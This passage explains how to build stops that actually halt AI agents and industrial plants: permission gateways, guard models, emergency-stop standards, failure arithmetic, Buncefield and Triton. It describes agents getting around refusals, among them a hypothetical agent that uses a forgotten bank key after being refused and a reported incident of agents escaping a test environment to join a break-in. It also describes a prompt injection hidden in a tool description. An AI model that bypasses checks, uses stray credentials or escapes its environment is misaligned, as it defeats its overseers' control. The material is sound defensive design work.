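The gateway now applies its rules to the completed form. Wu and colleagues describe a comparable transfer of 7,500 units of a digital currency. A root policy caps transfers at 10,000 units, and an operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any, so a careless change to the day-to-day rules can't raise the 10,000 limit. The transfer also needs evidence that the recipient is on an approved list, that the balance is sufficient and that enough people have approved. The check refuses the transfer if any of this evidence is missing, expired,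 contradictory or of unknown status.

If the payment passes, the gateway builds the bank instruction from the form it has just checked. It shouldn't forward the agent's original text, because the bank's software might read that text differently, for example by taking "4.000" as four euros instead of four thousand.

If the gateway crashes, payments stop because the agent has no key, even if nobody has written code to handle the crash. In a weaker design, the agent keeps the key and requests permission from the gateway before each payment. If the gateway doesn't respond, the outcome depends on the agent's own code, and a programmer who wants payments to be reliable may have written it to go ahead after three tries. Fatmi notes that communication protocols usually respond to failure by retrying or taking another path, which helps deliver messages but is a bad way to enforce a refusal.

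### One forgotten credential

Suppose the designer did all this, but two years ago a colleague copied a second bank key into the settings of a reporting script. The agent proposes a payment to an unapproved supplier, and the gateway refuses. The agent looks for another way to finish its task, finds the key in the settings file and pays the supplier directly. The money is lost even though every rule in the gateway worked correctly. PocketOS lost its database to a stray key in much the same way.

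Closing nine routes out of ten gives much less than 90% protection, because a refusal might lead an agent to look for the tenth. Wu and colleagues prove that every protected action has a valid permission behind it, assuming that every such action goes through the permission check. They note that without this assumption, any alternative path is a counterexample.

It's better to cancel every existing key at the bank and issue a single new one to the gateway than to search for stray keys. People search only where they expect to find something, but canceling the keys makes even forgotten copies useless. The company can also compare each day's bank statement with the gateway's log. A payment that appears only on the statement reveals a route that nobody listed. The company has already lost that payment, but it can close the route before the next one.

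B. (2026), in *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, offers a short test for such gaps. The document is one independent researcher's draft, a work in progress that was due to expire in November 2026. It asks five questions:

- Can the action proceed without permission from outside the executing system?
- Can the executing system approve its own action, or bypass or rewrite the permission?
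- Does the record of the permission exist before the action?
- Does a refusal, a timeout or missing evidence block the action?
- Does the final authority lie outside the executing system?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, B. calls the control a "surrogate boundary". The test is useful because many products offer signed logs of their decisions as proof of control. A signed entry can prove that a decision came before a payment, but not that the payment required that decision. In the example of the forgotten key, the answer to the first question would be yes even if the gateway's log were flawless.

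### Three designs for AI agents

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts an agent's tools instead of judging the model's requests. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and they often run with all the rights of the program that started them. *AgentBound* puts each server in a container, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. The server starts with no rights. A manifest, modelled on the permission lists of Android apps, declares which kinds of access the server needs, and the user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address.

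In one test, a tampered map server tried to contact an attacker's address, hidden in its code as a series of numbers, instead of Google's. AgentBound blocked the connection because the server had permission to contact only Google's address. Altogether, AgentBound stopped nine attacks, and five got past it. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine, plus up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started.

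AgentBound relies on the container software Docker, the Linux kernel, and the software that runs the servers' code. The kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, so this design can't meet Anderson's third requirement, although the kernel has had far more testing than any new gateway. AgentBound also installs a server's package before it switches on the network limits, so a malicious installation script could probably contact any address for a short time.

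*Faramesh* puts each action the agent proposes into a standard form, computes a short digital fingerprint of it, and decides whether to permit, defer or deny the action. If it permits the action, it issues a signed permission tied to that fingerprint. The program that carries out the action, called the executor, is supposed to reject any request without a matching permission.

Fatmi, who works for the company behind Faramesh, tested it on one Apple M1 computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.61 milliseconds. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a new action. When 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of one request, no duplicate action went through.

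These tests show that the executor Fatmi built to require a permission rejects requests that lack one, but not that every route in a real company leads to such an executor. Fatmi states the assumptions that the check is correctly placed on all paths and that executors obey it. Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, defining coverage as the share of attempts that did not result in an action without a valid permission. Read literally, this means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts did result in such an action, which conflicts with the bypass tests. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose.

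Faramesh's protection depends largely on how a company installs it. If executors receive their credentials only after Faramesh permits an action, as Fatmi suggests in optional implementation notes, the design is close to the payment gateway. But Faramesh can also run inside the agent's own program. An agent that can change that program can then change the check too, so the control fails B.'s second question.

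Fatmi groups "AgentBound-style constraints" with filters that act before execution and can't refuse an action once it is under way. That seems wrong, because AgentBound's container blocks forbidden connections while the tool is running. AgentBound and Faramesh are better seen as complementary. AgentBound can stop a tool from doing something nobody requested, which Faramesh would miss if the tool already had a valid permission. Unlike a container, Faramesh can compare an amount with a limit.

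*EBL-Core*, the execution-grant profile that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, is a specification other products could follow. It separates the decision to allow an action from the authority to perform it. A decision to allow an action produces a record of everything the decision relied on. Once verified, that record can lead to a *grant*, which works only once and only for that exact action.

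The developers tested a small program that implements the profile for transfers. It gave the expected result in all 34 test decisions and all 15 tests of what happens to a grant afterwards. They also ran 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one request succeeded in each trial. The tests exposed an ambiguity during development, when the deciding program and the verifying program gave different reasons for rejecting a transfer with no target. But the test program kept its grants in memory and moved no real money. The deciding and verifying programs also shared some code, so a mistake in that code could have gone undetected.

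Wu and colleagues assume that every route leads through the check, that the evidence is true, and that the executor does what the grant describes. The tests of all three designs support the claim that a check works on the requests that reach it, but each company has to establish whether every harmful action reaches the check in its own installation.

### Prompts and guard models

Writing "never pay an unapproved supplier" in the agent's instructions is much easier than building a gateway. But nothing then blocks the payment if the model doesn't follow the instruction or loses it, as Summer Yue's email agent did.

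A *guard model* is a second AI model that checks each proposed action before it runs. Unlike an instruction, it can block the action, but it can make mistakes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested four guards on 324 actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly, and the others roughly 60%. On actions from tasks with hidden hazards, the best guard's accuracy fell to 50%.

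They also had an agent carry out 45 complete tasks with such hazards. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, which also contained entries the agent should have kept. Without a guard, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guard, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guard made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had finished safely without it. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and current guards may do considerably better.

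Repeated attempts make a guard's errors more serious. The best guard's scores imply that it recognised about 70% of unsafe actions. If its misses were independent, an agent that tried three different unsafe actions would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one past it. In practice, a guard may consistently miss or consistently catch the same kind of action, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A fixed limit of 10,000 euros blocks any larger amount, however many times the agent tries.

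Guards are still useful because they can detect harm that no rule describes. A fixed rule is unlikely to specify which browser entries the user wants to keep. It makes sense to give the guard the same standing as Wu and colleagues' operational policy, so that it can refuse actions the fixed rules allow but can't override their refusals. Its mistakes can then block legitimate work, but they can't let through a payment that the rules forbid.

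### What the gateway costs

The computing delay is a few milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to produce a request and a bank takes longer to process it. Waiting for a person takes far longer.

Blocking legitimate work is usually the larger drawback. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a rule-based gateway for agents on a developer's own computer. It gave the expected answer in 13 of 14 cases, with an average delay of 0.198 milliseconds. In the remaining case, the agent tried to delete a temporary test folder, and the gateway refused outright when it should have asked the user. It had applied a rule against deleting the whole disk, whose address is "/", to every address beginning with that character. Nothing was lost, but a user who meets such refusals every day may well switch the gateway off.

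Permission lists cause similar trouble when they are incomplete. Bühler and colleagues had AI models write permission manifests for 296 popular MCP servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. They report 80.9% accuracy, but this figure is based on only 17 accepted manifests and four rejected ones, and the developers of 74% of the projects never replied. A more informative test compared generated and handwritten manifests for 48 servers. The two agreed on 787 of 816 entries. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions missing from the generated manifests, and a server would fail when it needed one of these. The other six were permissions found only in the generated manifests, which would give a server more access than it needed.

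Strict matching can also block good payments. In its basic form, EBL-Core voids a grant if the recorded context changes before the grant is used. In the worked transfer, that context includes the ledger's version number, which changes even when an unrelated payment is made. At the earlier example's rate of one change a minute, a three-minute wait for approval would void about 95% of grants, mostly because of harmless changes. A company could avoid this by recording only the facts that its rules use, but it would have to be sure it had included all of them.

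The opposite problem is a policy too coarse to catch harm done through permitted actions. One of the five attacks that AgentBound missed used a server that provides the time. The server's description hid an instruction telling the model to send cryptocurrency transfers through an address the attacker chose. The server that controlled the wallet had permission to make transfers, so the redirected transfer broke no rule. In another missed attack, the attacker inserted database commands into a request to a server that had permission to use the database.

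A payment gateway can be more precise, because it can check the recipient, the amount and the invoice. It can require that the account belongs to the supplier named on the invoice and that the invoice is still unpaid. This would stop the redirected transfer, but not payment of an invoice for printers the company never ordered, if somebody had entered both the invoice and the supplier in the records.

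The designer could add a rule that compares each invoice with purchase orders, then another that compares purchase orders with deliveries. Each new rule catches more fraud, but it also adds code and another set of records that might be wrong. Eventually the gateway is too large for anyone to check completely, which was one of Anderson's objections to GCOS III. A better design is probably to limit the gateway to a few rules about recipients, amounts and approvals, and to run the more elaborate fraud checks in separate programs that can request a refusal but can't make payments.

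## Building a protective stop into a machine or plant

A protective stop on a fuel tank has to close a valve, because fuel keeps flowing in until something does. A payment gateway, by contrast, can refuse a payment simply by not sending the money. The tank's stop also has to work after the ordinary controller has failed. Engineers have detailed rules for how such stops should behave, and they can estimate how often one will fail when needed.

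### The emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850, is the international standard for the emergency stop, typically a red button on a machine. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override every other function in every operating mode. The designer must also make sure that people can press the button without first considering the consequences, because there is no time for that when a colleague's sleeve is caught in a roller.

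The designer has to consider the effects of an emergency stop in advance. Suppose a grinding machine holds a steel part in place with an electromagnet. If the emergency stop button also cut power to the magnet, the part could fly off. ISO notes that such magnets may have to stay on, and the stop must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

After an emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset itself must not restart it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a stop cleared itself. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker.

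ISO does not allow an emergency stop to replace guards or automatic protection. The button helps only if somebody notices the danger and reaches it in time.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three ways to stop a machine, which differ in what happens to the power that drives its moving parts. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them.

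A *category 0* stop cuts the power at once. It is the simplest kind, and it doesn't rely on the drive electronics, which may be the part that has failed. But according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*, the machine coasts until friction overcomes inertia, and the sudden loss of power can throw internal mechanisms out of step. Category 0 therefore suits a machine that comes to rest quickly by itself.

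A *category 1* stop uses power to brake the machine, then cuts the power once the machine is at rest. This is better for a heavy saw blade that would otherwise spin for a minute, provided the drive still works well enough to brake. The main US electrical standard for machinery allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision added category 1. The choice between the two depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine.

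A *category 2* stop slows the machine to a standstill and leaves the power on. Some robots that share a workspace with people stop this way when a sensor detects someone approaching. OSHA explains that keeping the power on lets the robot resume sooner and reduces wear on its switches. Because the robot could still move, a safety system has to monitor the standstill and trigger an immediate stop if it detects movement. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 for emergency shutdown. A shared robot cell may therefore use a monitored standstill when people come and go, but it also needs a red emergency button that removes the power.

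### Why a chemical plant has to stop in sequence

Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that give off heat as they react, and cooling water carries the heat away. If someone cuts all the power, the feed pumps stop, but so does the cooling. The chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting, and the temperature and pressure rise until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts.

A safer shutdown begins by closing the feed valves while the cooling and the stirrer keep running. If the temperature still rises, the system injects an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction. The cooling stops only when the reaction has died down. Perez calls this a "sequenced shutdown" and notes that designers spread it over several layers, starting with an operator's response to an alarm, then automatic shutdown, then relief valves and physical containment.

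HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which must keep running to keep the plant safe. A spring can close a feed valve during a power cut, but a cooling pump needs power. The pump's power supply is therefore part of the safety system and may need a backup.

The tank is much simpler, because closing its inlet is enough. But the pump upstream should stop too, or it will push against the closed valve.

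### A safety instrumented system for the tank

A *safety instrumented system* brings a plant to a safe state automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. IEC 61511 is the standard for such systems in the process industry. A system of this kind has three parts:

- The *sensor* detects the danger. On the tank, this could be a switch near the top that the rising fuel operates, separate from the ordinary gauge.
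- The *logic* decides whether to act. It could be a simple relay or a dedicated safety controller.
- The *final element* carries out the stop. This would be a second inlet valve that the ordinary controller can't hold open.

In a fail-safe arrangement, the current that holds the valve open runs through the switch, so the valve closes if high fuel opens the switch, a wire breaks or the power fails. Perez points out that this is common industry practice, though the standard does not require it.

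A protective system in its own box can still depend on things it shares with the ordinary controller. HSE asks designers to account for all of these, including power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff. If the safety controller and the ordinary one were on the same circuit breaker, for example, they could lose power together. That would be harmless if the valve closed when the power failed, but not if a cooling pump had to keep running to keep the plant safe.

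An alarm prompting an operator to close the valve would be cheaper, but HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail to act correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in 100. In 2014, staff at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas received several alarms before a toxic release that killed four workers. According to Perez, the staff mistook the alarms for signs of a long-standing problem.

### How often the stop will fail

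HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may stop the plant when nothing is wrong, from dangerous failures, which may prevent a stop when one is needed. A dangerous failure can stay hidden for a long time. For example, a valve that has stood open all year looks the same whether or not it has seized. Operators find such faults with a *proof test*, which checks whether the system still works.

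The usual measure is the *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the stop won't work when the level reaches the limit. For one chain of sensor, logic and valve, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the simplified formula

λ*T* / 2

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and *T* is the time between tests. Suppose the tank's stop has 2 such failures per million hours, or about one in 57 years, and the company tests it once a year, which is 8,760 hours. The chance of a failure during the year is then 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0175. A failure is equally likely at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. Halving 0.0175 gives about 0.0088.

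The rate λ is the sum of the rates for the three parts. Suppose the sensor accounts for 0.5 failures per million hours, the logic for 0.1 and the valve for 1.4. The valve contributes about 0.0061 of the 0.0088, so a better sensor would help little.

Industry groups these probabilities into *safety integrity levels* (SILs). A chart by PR electronics, which makes industrial signal equipment, gives these ranges for stops that are rarely needed:

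| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The tank's stop falls in SIL 2. If the ordinary controls let the fuel reach the limit once in ten years, the tank will overflow about once in 1,100 years. A company with 100 such tanks should therefore expect an overflow about every 11 years.

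HSE restricts the formula to stops that the plant needs at most once a year and at most twice per test interval. The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and that the resulting probability is small. A low probability isn't enough for a SIL claim, because the standards also set requirements for fault tolerance and for the process of designing and maintaining the system.

### Two channels, shared failures and voting

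A second complete channel, with its own sensor, logic and valve, would reduce the risk because either channel could stop the flow, so overfilling would require both to fail. If the channels failed independently, the average probability that both had failed would be (λ*T*)² / 3, or about 0.0001. The divisor is 3 because each channel's probability of having failed rises steadily from zero after each test, and the average of the square of such a quantity is a third of its final square.

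But some causes disable both channels at once. Dirt in the fuel may jam both valves, or a technician may wire both switches incorrectly. Suppose 10% of dangerous failures are shared in this way, and call that fraction β. The average becomes

((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

The first term, for two separate failures, is about 0.00008. The second, for shared failures, is about 0.00088. The total is 0.00096, just inside the SIL 3 range, and shared failures make up more than nine-tenths of it. Adding a third identical channel would barely help, because the shared term would stay at 0.00088. It would help much more to reduce β, for example by using a different kind of sensor or a valve from another manufacturer.

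A second channel also adds *false trips*, which are stops when nothing is wrong. These waste time, and in a chemical plant each one means another shutdown and restart. They also give staff a reason to disconnect the system. To reduce them, a designer can install three channels and have the system stop only when at least two signal a stop, which is called *two-out-of-three voting*. A single faulty channel then can't cause a stop or prevent one.

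Suppose each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, a tenth of these signals are shared, and repairs take a day. The arrangements then compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| Two channels, either can stop the flow | 0.00096 | One in about 5 years |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0011 | One in about 100 years |

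Voting is slightly worse than two channels at stopping the flow, because any two failures out of three disable it, but it almost eliminates false trips. In practice, the vote is often among sensors only. If a single valve then stops the flow, its 0.0061 probability of failure on demand still applies, and the stop as a whole is still in SIL 2.

Testing more often is sometimes cheaper than adding equipment. A single channel tested monthly has an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0007, lower than that of two channels tested once a year. But a test helps only with the faults it can find. In an HSE example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and the plant can test it fully only during a shutdown every four years, so its average is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months would find faults that account for 0.009 of the yearly rate, such as a stuck valve,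 and reduce the average to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test would leave it at 0.014, because moving the valve part of the way doesn't test whether it closes fully.

### Buncefield

A tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London overflowed even though it had both a gauge and a separate high-level switch. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator for major accident hazards in England and Wales.

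On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. The gauge system's three high-level alarms all relied on the same reading, so none sounded. The level then reached the independent switch, which should have sounded its own alarm and closed the valves but did neither.

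Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5:37, and a vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 6:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

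The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and returning it to the horizontal put the switch back into service. Lowering it disabled the switch, because that position was meant for tanks where the danger was a low level. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The supplier didn't explain this, and the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it.

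The test itself could therefore disable the switch. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a technician leaves a stop disabled after a test and nobody notices until the next one. This adds about 0.01 to the average probability of failure, however often the tests take place. That is more than the 0.0088 from all the tank's hardware faults. A test should end with a check that the system is back in service. A device that can't stay in the wrong position is better still. After the explosion, the supplier added a pin that kept the lever from going below the horizontal.

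The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor. They didn't record all the faults, and nobody found the cause. If staff clear faults without recording them, the failure rate λ in the company's calculations can be far below the real one.

Comparing the gauge with another measurement might have revealed that it was stuck. The displayed level stayed flat for two and a half hours while fuel arrived at 550 cubic metres an hour, and later 900. But the supervisors had no separate reading of the flow in this pipeline, and nobody told them when it increased. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge system could warn of a mismatch between the expected and measured movement of fuel, but apparently nobody had set up this function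 correctly for Tank 912 that night.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but they depended on the same people. One contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same managers failed to track faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority observes that staff depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often left disabled. Multiplying the two failure probabilities as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of both devices failing.

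The supervisors' screen also showed a red emergency button that was supposed to close all the valves on the sides of the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. A single test that followed the signal from the button to the valves would have revealed the missing connection.

### When a maintenance override becomes a bypass

Staff sometimes have a good reason to disable a protective stop. A technician may need to replace the tank's high-level switch without interrupting deliveries, so the company *overrides* the switch, which makes the logic temporarily ignore its signal. The override becomes a bypass if it stays in place, for example because the work takes longer than planned, the shift changes, or the new switch trips whenever someone reconnects it.

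Buncefield had similar lapses. Staff knew in early April 2004 that the old switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, but they kept using the tank and didn't get a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without one for at least nine months. The shift handover forms covered only one of the site's three pipelines and recorded the situation at the end of the shift, not what happened during it.

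Even short overrides can make a very reliable stop much less reliable. Overriding the stop for eight hours a year adds about 0.0009 to its average probability of failure on demand. This raises the single channel's probability of 0.0088 by about 10%, but nearly doubles the pair's 0.00096. Operators can avoid the increase by keeping fuel from flowing during the override, or by having someone stand at the tank with an independent way to measure the level and close the valve.

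The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which, according to EU-OSHA, applies from 20 January 2027, sets conditions for running a machine with a protective device disabled. The selector that allows this must disable all other control modes. Hazardous functions may run only while someone keeps operating a control, and only in reduced-risk conditions. It must not be possible to trigger them by acting on the machine's sensors. If a machine can't meet all of these conditions, other measures must make the work area safe.

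A programmer working inside a robot's safety fence holds a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it harder in panic stops the robot. OSHA also gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres a second for this work, so that the programmer has time to step aside.

An override on a tank may last for hours, so nobody can hold a switch the whole time. Instead, the company can require a written request that names the device, the reason, the approver, the substitute protection and an end time. At the end time, a timer in the safety logic restores the protection, and the valve should close if the device is still disconnected. Anyone who needs more time has to ask for a new approval, preferably from someone who isn't under pressure to keep the fuel flowing.

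The log should automatically record when each override starts and ends, and be kept where the people using the override can't edit it. It can also help find faults, since a switch that staff override nine times in a month probably needs repair. Settings need similar care, because raising an alarm limit can have the same effect as disabling the alarm. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings, although investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short values computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed those settings since the last inspection.

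### Triton

A software safety layer can also fail because someone attacks it. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant that press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. Perez recounts that its makers built it to reprogram the safety controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

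The fail-safe design worked in the sense that the controllers shut the plant down when the attack disturbed them. But it was luck that the attack disturbed them. A more careful attacker might have left them looking normal until an emergency shutdown was needed.

The reliability arithmetic assumes that failures are random, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An attacker can choose the moment and disable every identical channel at once. Three controllers running the same software could all fail together, and voting wouldn't help. Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with a reference monitor therefore applies to safety controllers too.

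Some protection should work without software. HSE recommends combining different technologies, such as electronic systems and relief valves, and prefers simple solutions to complex ones. A spring-loaded relief valve has no program to rewrite, although someone with access to the plant can still block it.

### What carries over to software agents

Several of these practices work for the invoice agent with little change. After a stop, the agent should stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset shouldn't send the payments that were waiting. The check also needs its own "sensor", such as the bank's record of past payments, because the agent edits the ledger. Its "valve" is the gateway's control of the bank key. A test should send a forbidden payment through the whole chain to a test account and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

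The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it doesn't detect a validation signal within a set time. A gateway can work the same way by accepting payments only while a separate monitoring program renews permission every minute. If the monitor crashes or the connection breaks, payments stop. The gateway has to run the timer, because an agent that timed itself might continue after the permission expired.

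The stop categories also have rough counterparts. Revoking the agent's credentials at once resembles category 0 and is the right choice when nobody trusts the agent to wind down its own work. But it may leave a transfer half recorded and ten payments queued at the bank. A sequenced stop would block new payments, cancel the queue, settle the unfinished transfer and then revoke the credentials. Pausing the model while its program keeps running with live credentials is closer to category 2, which is fine for a routine break but not for an emergency.

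Other parts of plant safety depend on physics. A spring can close a valve without power or instructions, but software has no equivalent for work it must still do after a failure, such as cancelling queued payments. Another computer has to do that work, and it needs power, a connection and its own valid credentials.

The failure arithmetic applies even less well to software. Valves stick at fairly steady rates that engineers can measure, but a software bug gives the same wrong answer every time the same conditions arise. Two copies of a payment-checking program share nearly all their bugs, so β is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection. Two guard models trained on similar data may also make many of the same mistakes.

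A payment check may also have to refuse something every day, whereas an overfill switch may have to act only once in ten years. With daily demands, λ*T* / 2 no longer applies, and a hidden fault that lasts half a year could let through more than a hundred bad payments.

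## Deciding who may order a stop and where it takes effect

A grinding machine has a red button that anyone standing next to it may press to stop it, but an AI agent has no single button. The company that uses the agent, the bank that holds the money, the provider that runs the model and the owner of the data centre can each cut off a part of it, and often none of them can stop all of it. An order to stop therefore has to reach someone who controls the right part and is both allowed and willing to act.

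### Six places to cut off an AI agent

Feldgoise and colleagues divide the possible stops into levels, from the software an agent uses down to the chips and buildings it runs on. At each level somebody has technical control, and this "intervention owner" may have had no part in developing the AI system. The levels allow narrow stops as well as broad ones. A network operator, for example, can block a single address or disconnect many at once. Perez gives a similar list and adds what survives each kind of cut. For the invoice agent, the options look roughly like this:

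| Where the stop takes effect | Who controls it | What else stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: end the agent's program | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The agent's other work | Requests already sent, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
| Credentials: cancel the bank key | The company and its bank | Anything else that uses the same key | The agent, which may look for another route |
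| Model access: stop answering requests | The model provider | One customer's agents, or every customer's | The agent's program, and agents that use other models |
| Network: block addresses | The company's network staff, or an internet or cloud provider | Other services at those addresses | The program itself, and work already handed to other systems |
| Chip: disconnect it | The data-centre operator | Other jobs on that chip | Copies on other chips |
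| Data centre: cut the power | The operator or the electricity company | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |

Suppose the agent starts paying a fraudster. Cancelling its bank key stops new payments at once and affects nobody outside the company. Suspending the company's account with the model provider would also stop the company's customer-service chatbot. Cutting power to the provider's data centre would disrupt thousands of people outside the company and might destroy the logs of what the agent did. None of these steps cancels payments already queued at the bank.

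A broader stop may be necessary when nobody knows where the agent is running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face couldn't switch off the agents, and OpenAI, which controlled them, didn't know until then that they were responsible.

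Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop first determine where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. A company can settle some of these questions in advance, for instance by keeping emergency contacts for its bank and model provider somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent.

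If several owners must act together, someone also has to coordinate them. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". None of the laws Perez surveys requires the companies behind an AI agent to help one another stop it.

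### Chips that need a regular permission signal

An ordinary off-switch does nothing until somebody uses it, but some proposed chips would stop by default, like the tank's spring-loaded valve. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* describes a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each data-centre chip could need a message from "the authorities" every minute and stop working if none arrived. Perez discusses similar designs, in which a chip needs a licence or authorisation that its manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

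These are proposals, and no law in Perez's survey requires such chips. American export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, but don't provide a way to stop the chips once they are running.

The length of each permission involves a trade-off. A signalling service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If chips stop after a single missed minute, each of those outages halts every data centre that relies on the service. If a permission lasts a day, the chips can keep working through most outages, but a dangerous system may keep running for up to 24 hours after the regulator decides to stop it.

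It is also hard to detect at the chip level which jobs are dangerous. Unless the system can issue a separate permission for each job, withholding the signal stops a hospital's work along with the rogue agent's. Older chips without the mechanism would be unaffected, and anyone who gained control of the signal could shut down other people's computers. Above all, somebody still has to decide whether to renew the permission, and on what evidence.

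### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a means of stopping is incomplete until someone settles four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are simple for an escalator because the button stops the steps, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. With an AI agent, control is divided among companies, much of the evidence belongs to the developer, and the agent itself may be able to alter that evidence.

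The break-even calculation for refusals also applies to stops. A stop that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *H* is worthwhile when the chance of that loss exceeds *C*/*H*. Suppose pausing the invoice agent for an afternoon costs 50 euros, and a compromised agent would lose the company 40,000. The company should pause it if the chance of compromise is more than 1 in 800, and an odd-looking payment might be enough to show that it is. Withdrawing the model from every customer might cost 5 million euros. A possible loss of 40,000 euros could never justify that, but a possible loss of 500 million would if its chance were above 1%.

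A narrow stop that causes little disruption can therefore be open to many people. California made a similar distinction after a refinery fire in 2012. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A company could go further with its invoice agent and let any accounts clerk pause new payments, while reserving a full shutdown for a manager. Restarting should need more authority than pausing, because a mistaken pause causes a delay, but a mistaken restart may let the fraud continue. The gateway should also check who sent the order, since some agents have obeyed forged ones.

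The person who notices the harm may not have the authority to order a stop. Perez points out that banks and hospitals often see an AI system fail before its provider does, but they can't inspect the model and depend on the provider's account of it. Airlines also depend on aircraft manufacturers, but they have their own engineers, and independent accident investigators can examine the manufacturer's claims. A company that uses an AI agent can reduce this dependence by keeping its own logs of what the agent requested and what happened next.

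### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure set in advance. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

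| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible but absent, for lack of authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible but absent, for lack of technology | 126 |

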